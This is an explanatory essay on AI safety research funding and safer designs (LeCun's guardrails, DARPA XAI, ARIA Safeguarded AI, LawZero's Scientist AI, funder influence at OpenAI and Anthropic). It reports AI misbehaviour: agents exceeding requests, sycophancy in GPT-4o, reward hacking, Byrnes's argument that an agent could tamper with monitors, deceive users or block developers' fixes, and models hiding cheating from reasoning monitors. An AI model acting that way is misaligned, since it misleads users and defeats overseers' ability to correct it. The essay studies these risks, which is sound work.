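Wide use helps people find faults in language models. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, on the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. The most common complaint, made in 43 percent of the reports, is that an agent did more than the user asked. Only 3.4 percent describe severe harm. The reports are unverified, and a language model sorted them into categories, so the collection is more useful for finding kinds of misbehaviour than for measuring how common they are.

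Mass use has also created a commercial reason to build models that flatter people. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. Users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway.

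The arithmetic of human feedback shows how a mild taste for praise can turn into a constant habit. Take two answers to the same question that are equally good, except that one compliments the user, and suppose that people choose the flattering one 55 percent of the time. Under the formula that OpenAI's reward models use, the flattering answer gets a reward that is higher by

ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2.

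Reinforcement learning then shifts the model toward the higher reward, with a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If the two answers were equally likely before, the best trade-off makes the flattering one e^(0.2/β) times as likely as the other, where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, that ratio is about 7.4, so the model gives the flattering answer 88 percent of the time, although people preferred it only 55 percent of the time.

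AlphaZero never learned to flatter because it was trained on game results, but any system that learned from human approval could, whatever its design. In OpenAI's early experiments, a simulated robot hand, controlled by a system that wasn't a language model, learned to look as if it was holding a ball. Flattery is best understood as a result of whose approval a company trains its system to win, which in this case was its customers'. In November 2026, Gray Swan still recorded a rate of 17 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen on its flattery test.

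### Would other designs be safer?

David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in their 2025 essay on the "era of experience" for a return to agents that learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. The rewards would come from measurements of the world. If a user asked for help getting fit, for example, the system might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked into a reward, then adjust the combination based on whether the user seemed satisfied.

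Silver and Sutton concede that such agents would give people fewer chances to intervene, and may be harder to interpret if they move away from human ways of thinking. They also see advantages for safety. An agent that keeps learning could notice that people are unhappy and change its behaviour, and developers could correct a bad reward gradually before it did much harm. Experiments in the physical world take time, which would slow the agent's progress.

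Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that learns somewhat as a brain does, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He thinks the approach could lead to very powerful AI, so its safety worries him. If the reward comes from a heart monitor, a capable agent can earn it by interfering with the monitor. If it comes from the user's satisfaction, the agent can earn it by deceiving or pressuring the user. Byrnes doubts that gradual correction would help, because an agent that plans ahead may find that correction would reduce its reward. For example, an agent might earn 10 points a day by cheating and expect only 4, as it now counts them, after its developers fix the problem. It then gains by preventing the fix, as long as doing so reduces its reward by less than 6 points a day.

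This reasoning is a version of an older argument that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to avoid being shut down. Philosophers disagree about how much that argument proves. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* cites J. Dmitri Gallow, who in 2024 found "grains of truth" in the argument but thought the case for catastrophe as the default outcome was greatly overstated.

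The evidence favours Byrnes on one point, since the boat, the robot hand and the coding agents all exploited their rewards without being very intelligent. He extrapolates from such cases when he predicts that a far more capable agent would resist correction. Silver and Sutton's hope that developers could keep correcting the reward is also untested at scale. The low cheating rates of OpenAI's latest models suggest that developers can reduce this behaviour with effort, but those models were first trained on human text, which an agent trained purely by experience would lack. Physical experiments are slow, which is an obstacle for robots but would do little to restrain an agent that learned in a simulator or on the internet.

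Yann LeCun claims that his designs would be safer than language models, which he considers impossible to control completely. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) and later talks, he describes a machine that uses a world model to predict the result of each possible plan, then chooses the plan with the lowest total cost:

total cost = cost of failing at the task + cost of breaking a guardrail.

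In a machine that chooses actions by comparing their total penalties, guardrails would be built in as penalties that users could not remove by talking to it. For example, a kitchen robot carrying a knife might have to choose between a 10-second route that passes close to a person and a 15-second route that passes nobody. If each second counts as 1 and passing close to a person adds 100, the short route totals 110 and the long route 15, so the robot takes the long route. A language model trained to refuse dangerous requests has no such separate check unless its developers add one.

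But the check applies only to the predicted future. If the world model leaves out a child behind the counter, the short route has a cost of 10 and the robot takes it. Somebody also has to write guardrails that cover every serious danger without forbidding ordinary work, and the people who built expert systems had great trouble writing complete rules even for computer orders. Byrnes made a similar objection to LeCun's design in 2023. Yoshua Bengio would rather build a system that has no goals of its own. LeCun's claim that his design would be safer is still a conjecture. No company has deployed a general-purpose machine of this kind, so there are no cheating rates or accident records to compare with those of language models.

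## Attempts by funders to steer AI toward safer designs

Nobody can test whether LeCun's guardrails would work until somebody builds a general-purpose machine with them. Companies have little reason to pay for that while language models sell so well. A few governments and donors have intervened, some by paying researchers to develop a different kind of system and others by buying influence over a company that was building the most advanced AI systems.

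### Differential technology development

Most of these attempts follow a strategy called differential technology development, which means funding protective or safer technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) use clean energy as their model in *Differential technology development*. Governments that supported low-emission technologies changed the order in which technologies became available and so reduced the harm from older ones.

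One technology can make another less harmful, as a filter does for a coal plant, or replace it, as a wind turbine does. In AI, a program that watches an agent for misbehaviour is like the filter, and a capable system with no goals of its own would be like the turbine. Sandbrink and colleagues think promoting such technologies can still help late in the spread of a harmful one, which matters for language models because hundreds of millions of people already use them.

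The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the idea in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom also conjectured that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. *Differential technological development*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the two ideas are compatible, because the order in which technologies arrive can matter even if they all arrive eventually.

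Suppose a dangerous kind of AI will arrive in 2030 and a reliable protection against it in 2035, and each unprotected year carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe over the five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent. A grant that brings the protection forward by two years reduces this to 5.9 percent. But if the research also brings the dangerous system forward by one year, the gap is four years and the chance is 7.8 percent. If it brings the dangerous system forward by three years, the gap is six years and the chance is 11.4 percent, which is higher than it would have been without the grant.

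Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as safety research and then helped to produce ChatGPT, which shows that the risk of safety research speeding up AI development is real. The method's defenders can reply that it also made models much better at doing what people ask, and that some other method would soon have made chatbots useful. Both replies are plausible, but nobody has measured how much sooner the method brought either the dangers or the protections.

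### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA planned its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and funded research from 2017 to 2021. Press reports at the start put the budget at about $70 million. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), the programme's manager, David Gunning, listed the questions that a user needs an AI system to answer, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?". DARPA's concern was mostly practical. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022), machines would be less effective if they could not explain their decisions to users.

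*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha) divides the work into making models that are easier to explain, designing ways to present the explanations, and studying the psychology of what makes an explanation good. Research teams tried three strategies for the models. Some trained neural networks to use features that people could recognise, some used models with a simpler structure, and others left the network unchanged and probed it from outside.

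Probing is the easiest to follow. Imagine a network that is 90 percent confident that a photograph shows a truck:

1. A program covers one part of the photograph at a time and asks the network again.
2. With the wheels covered, the confidence falls to 35 percent. With the sky covered, it falls only to 89 percent.
3. The wheels therefore account for 55 points of the confidence and the sky for one.
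4. The display shades the wheels, so the user can see what the network relied on.

If the road had turned out to matter more than the wheels, the user would know to be careful about trucks parked in fields.

The teams tested their explanations on people, which researchers had often neglected to do. Users preferred decisions that came with an explanation. Explanations helped most when the system was wrong, and did little to improve performance when the task was easy. Complicated explanations could worsen performance because they took so much effort to read. No single method suited every purpose. The programme produced a public collection of software tools rather than a new kind of AI.

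DARPA had expected a conflict between accuracy and explanation, since the most accurate models tended to be the hardest to explain. This is the most common objection to funding safer designs, which may perform worse and therefore go unused. The programme responded by developing a range of methods so that each user could choose a balance. In practice the market favoured accuracy, and while DARPA's teams were explaining networks that classified images, companies moved on to far larger and more capable language models.

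The programme never tried very hard to replace neural networks. Gunning had already called machine learning "the core technology" in his slides. As of late 2026, the explanation overseers use most is a language model's written reasoning, which developers encouraged because it improved the model's answers. This reasoning can answer Gunning's first question in ordinary words, but it may leave out the real reason.

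### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder somewhat like DARPA, started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 and has given it £59 million. Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI* describes the original goal as a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA wanted the gatekeeper to give quantitative guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

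Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, sets out a method that works roughly like this:

1. People, helped by AI, write a mathematical model of a system such as a power grid.
2. They write a specification of acceptable behaviour. It might set a maximum for the probability of harm, compared with doing nothing.
3. AI agents search for a control program that meets the specification, together with a certificate, which is a mathematical object that proves it does.
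4. A small program that people have good reason to trust checks the certificate.

A certificate can be very hard to find and easy to check, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. Take an invented water tank that must never hold more than 60 litres. It starts with at most 50. Each minute a fifth of the water drains away, and then up to 10 litres flow in. An AI agent proposes the number 50 as a certificate. To check it, suppose the tank holds 50 litres or less at some moment. A minute later it holds at most

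0.8 × 50 + 10 = 50.

The level can therefore never pass 50. No amount of testing could prove this, because a test covers only a limited time.

The guarantee holds only if the model in step 1 is accurate. If a storm can bring 15 litres a minute, the level can rise from 50 to 55, then 59, then 62.2, and the tank overflows in three minutes even though its certificate is valid. Ammann's plan therefore also includes monitoring that compares the real system with its model. As AI agents take over more of the proofs, people's main job becomes checking the assumptions and specifications.

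In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled a competition for £18 million to train specialised AI models for this work. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that he would choose no winner. ARIA moved the money to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

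The applications changed too. In April 2025 the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine British teams would work on guarantees for AI in safety-critical settings. One team interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply-chain workers and built mathematical models of their work. ARIA let the nine projects finish but dropped the planned second round. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it now funds eight cybersecurity projects, worth £22 million, which will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure, including code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027, so its main results are still to come. The best evidence that the method can work comes from an earlier DARPA programme, in which mathematically verified software on a helicopter withstood sustained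 attacks by testers.

ARIA first hoped to build an international consensus that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper, but Ammann now considers a timely consensus less likely. The programme now mostly uses commercial AI to protect other systems. This may be very useful, but it no longer offers a replacement for language models.

Critics of government technology policy often object that funders pick badly. Funders can't avoid bad choices, and Dalrymple's account suggests that being allowed to abandon one quickly is valuable. ARIA misjudged what it would need to pay for, but it stopped before spending the £18 million on models that might have been out of date within a year. Japan's ministry kept its Fifth Generation project going for a decade while ordinary computers overtook it.

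ARIA's plan could also speed up dangerous capabilities. ARIA will publish the tools, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models on them. He calls this a "win-win", because models that get better at proofs will make the tools more valuable. A model trained this way also has less room to cheat, since it must prove that its program works in every case and not just pass some tests. A program that accepts every even year as a leap year might pass a few tests, but it could never be proved correct. But a model that learns to prove things about software also learns to understand software, and will probably be better at breaking into it. Whether the plan does more good than harm depends on whether defenders start using the tools before attackers start using the models.

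### LawZero and Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a researcher in the Canadian programme that kept neural network research going, has made the most direct attempt to replace the usual design. He launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with 15 staff and nearly $30 million. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) names Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn and the foundation Open Philanthropy among the donors. The money was enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that a Gates Foundation grant helped bring the total above US$35 million that August.

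Bengio thinks language models acquire unwanted goals because they learn to imitate people, who want to survive and get their way, and because developers then reward them for pleasing people. His alternative, Scientist AI, is meant to predict what will happen without preferring any outcome. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages.

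Software converts the training data into statements and separates facts from claims. For example, "The product is safe" becomes "the manufacturer said in an advertisement that the product is safe". Only statements such as direct measurements and proofs count as facts.

**Prediction.** A network called the Predictor learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given all this evidence. Suppose 60 percent of similar products are safe. Manufacturers advertise 95 percent of the safe ones as safe, and 85 percent of the unsafe ones. By Bayes' rule, the advertisement raises the probability that this one is safe only to

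(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85) ≈ 0.63.

If 90 percent of safe products but only 10 percent of unsafe ones pass a laboratory test, a pass would raise the probability that a product is safe to 94 percent. A model trained to imitate text might just learn to write that products are safe. Training must also never reward the Predictor for what happens after someone acts on its answer. This requirement, which Bengio and colleagues call "consequence invariance", rules out the kind of reinforcement learning that produces a coding agent.

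**Use behind a guardrail.** Separate software, which people can inspect, decides what to do with the predictions. Before it releases an answer or lets an agent act, it asks the Predictor how likely harm is, compared with doing nothing. If the chance of harm would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, the difference on the logarithmic scale the paper uses is

ln(0.005 / 0.995) − ln(0.001 / 0.999) ≈ 1.6.

With the limit set at 1, the system would withhold the answer.

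The paper proves, under stated assumptions, that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, because the guardrail would let a serious plan through only if the Predictor underestimated harm in many answers at once. Suppose a plan needs 20 particular wrong answers, and each has a one in ten chance of occurring by accident. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 is one in 10²⁰.

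However, a single cause could produce all 20 errors together, just as one motive can lead a person to tell 20 lies. The proof therefore depends heavily on assuming that such coordinated patterns are rare among the networks that training starts from, and that nothing in training favours them. Leaving out rewards for consequences makes this more plausible. But the Predictor still learns from human writing, and the step meant to stop it from absorbing human motives exists only as a list of requirements. Bengio and colleagues say they have no finished algorithm for sorting claims from facts.

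They also acknowledge that the proof does not cover honest mistakes or people who misuse accurate predictions. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the proof alone does not show that a larger agent built on the Predictor would be safe. This last gap matters most commercially, since customers mainly pay for agents. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a wider system that would also need independent checks and controls.

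The lack of proof that the design is safe is a fair objection, but it also applies to language models, which developers have already released to the public. An unproven design in a laboratory calls for experiments, which LawZero has proposed. LawZero's published research so far consists mainly of theory and experiments on existing models. In one experiment, researchers disturbed the inner workings of open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the models could usually identify which sentence had been affected.

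LawZero claims that its design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because both come from honest prediction. This only partly answers the objection that safer designs perform worse, because customers want AI that writes software, which even a perfectly accurate forecaster doesn't do. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero is for now working on a guardrail to attach to other companies' models. A guardrail can be useful without outperforming an agent, but it must rarely block harmless steps. If it wrongly blocks one step in a thousand, it will interrupt about 63 percent of harmless 1,000-step jobs at least once.

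In September 2026 Canada and Germany gave LawZero C$300 million, several times everything it had raised before. Most of its money now comes from governments, although it became a nonprofit to insulate itself from both market and government pressure. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that it will open an office in Berlin and set up computers in Canada with two Canadian companies. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity". In a February declaration about depending less on foreign technology, the two governments had named LawZero as a possible area for cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Like DARPA's planners in 1983, Bengio found public money partly by offering governments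 something else they wanted, in this case more control over their own technology.

### Buying influence over a company

In 2017, Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. The foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected to do more good through the partnership than through the money. Two of OpenAI's safety researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were already advising the foundation.

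Open Philanthropy's grant made up about a fifth of all donations to OpenAI's nonprofit, so a board seat was a reasonable thing to get in exchange. But by July 2019 OpenAI had created its capped-profit company and taken $1 billion from Microsoft. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Amodei and others had left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year as an independent director rather than the foundation's representative.

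In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and Toner soon left the board. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they could not run the company without its staff and Microsoft's computers. Open Philanthropy's grant, made when OpenAI was small, had bought a share of that legal power but could not buy control over the staff or the computers.

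Anthropic's first investors shared many of its founders' worries. Tallinn led a $124 million investment in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, took part. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried also spoke of reducing risks from AI, invested about $500 million. FTX collapsed that year, and in 2024 its administrators sold the shares for about $1.3 billion to buyers with no particular interest in safety.

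Anthropic's founders tried to protect its mission in other ways. They gave a trust, whose members own no shares in the company, the right to choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. In 2023 the company promised not to train or release more capable models if its safety measures had fallen behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that stopping alone would do little good if less careful competitors carried on. By then Amazon and Google had invested billions in the company, and a pause would have been very expensive.

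Anthropic's argument might be right, since a pause by one company does little to reduce the risk from other companies. But that was also true when it made the promise, and donors and employees had reason to value the promise because it was meant to hold even when competition made it hard to keep. As far as is publicly known, neither the early investors nor the trust prevented the change. It is unclear whether the early investments made the world safer overall, because they helped create a company that does a lot of safety research and is also one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

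In an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio (2026) urges those who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He writes that he spent years playing down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to continue the work he loved. If company staff feel the same temptation, the concerned insiders a funder relies on may become less concerned over time. But a company without such people might behave worse, which is why the Anthropic case remains hard to judge.

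### How the budgets compare

The three research programmes together cost less than Alphabet expected to invest per day in 2026. The conversions below assume $1.33 to the pound and 72 U.S. cents to the Canadian dollar.

| Programme | Budget | In U.S. dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | about $70 million | $70 million |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | $78 million |
| LawZero | US$35 million and C$300 million | $251 million |
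| Total | | about $400 million |

At its planned rate of $205 billion a year, Alphabet would spend $400 million in roughly 17 hours. Yann LeCun's start-up raised $1 billion, two and a half times that amount, in one round before it was three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

The safety funding could still have been large enough to be useful despite this ratio. Alphabet's figure includes buildings and equipment for many other services, while most of the $400 million pays for research. The Canadian grants for neural networks were even smaller, yet they contributed to a method that became dominant in the field. LawZero's budget is many times the cost of the computing for GPT-3's final training run, so LawZero can test its ideas on a reasonably large model.

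The ratio shows that none of these funders can afford to develop a rival to the leading models of 2026 by the same methods. If Scientist AI works at a small scale, a company or a much richer government will have to decide to build the large version. AlexNet spread because companies could immediately use it to make money, but they may not be able to do the same with a safer design.

### Prizes, contracts and public computers

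Funders can influence design more cheaply by offering prizes than by paying for the work themselves. DARPA's driverless car races drew in teams that its ordinary contracts had missed. Those races had a clear test of success, which was whether a car reached the end of the course, but there is no comparable test for safety. A safety prize would have to reward something narrower, such as a monitor that catches sabotage the organisers have planted in an agent's work. Entrants would then get good at catching the kind of sabotage that organisers plant. Keeping the test cases secret, as the National Bureau of Standards did in the speech contests, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

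Grant conditions can spread useful work. ARIA requires most of the teams building its tools to publish them under licences that allow reuse. DARPA's speech researchers had to explain their methods to one another, and Carnegie Mellon improved its recogniser as a result. But a condition works only if the recipient needs the money. A company with billions in quarterly revenue would not change its training methods for a $2 million safety grant.

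Public computing power helps researchers who have no machines to test their ideas on. In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) joined a British project that offers alignment researchers dedicated computing power, grants of up to C$1.8 million and venture capital from private investors. Publicly funded computers usually contain the same chips that companies use for language models. LawZero (2026), for example, accepted a donation of computing resources from Nvidia. Public computing can therefore favour designs that suit those chips, as in Hooker's hardware lottery.

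Purchasing rules may have more effect because companies want the sale. The U.S. Navy changed civilian nuclear power by buying reactors for its own use. A health service, a bank or a defence ministry could refuse to buy an AI agent unless a monitor reading its written reasoning can catch, for example, 90 percent of planted misbehaviour, with no more than one false alarm in a hundred ordinary jobs. If keeping two versions of a model costs more than making one version with readable reasoning, the requirement would protect other customers too.

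The wording would matter, because a rule that reasoning must contain no signs of cheating would reward models for hiding their cheating, as Google discovered by accident. The test has to compare what the monitor reports with what the agent did. Customers would also have to accept a model that might be slower or less capable, so each has a reason to leave the demand to others. Governments are better placed to make the demand first because they buy in large amounts and are supposed to care about risks to others.

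### The case for neuro-symbolic AI

Some people want governments to choose the next approach outright. In *American AI Leadership Should Not Be Defined By Machine Learning*, a report for the New Lines Institute in Washington, Carchidi argues that the United States should back neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic AI. For example, a network might extract facts from a doctor's notes, and a program could then apply written rules to check for dangerous drug combinations. People could inspect and correct the rules, while the network would handle the messy language that expert systems could not.

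Carchidi wants federal research agencies to give this work priority in their long-term plans, and the National Science Foundation to open an institute for it. He also wants Congress to fund the increases in basic research that it promised in a 2022 law, and he proposes targeted export controls on chips and models. According to Carchidi, federal agencies allocated $1.8 billion to AI research in 2023, far less than the $67.2 billion in American private investment.

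He uses the history of Strategic Computing to warn against officials who believe that the current technique leads straight to intelligent machines. But he makes the same kind of prediction when he calls neuro-symbolic AI the "ideal candidate" for the next dominant paradigm, so that history is a reason for caution about his view too. He also considers machine learning fundamentally limited in reasoning and planning. Language models have since become far better at both, most obviously in mathematics and programming, so the limits look less fundamental than they did.

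Companies are also combining the two approaches without being told to, as DeepMind did in AlphaProof, and ARIA hopes to do something similar for software. This supports Carchidi's technical judgment but weakens his case for public money, at least where the combination already sells. The case for public money is stronger for uses where mistakes have serious consequences and the market is small. An institute for those uses could test neuro-symbolic systems against ordinary language models on the same problems, without assuming which would do better, and Congress could close it after five years if the language models performed better.
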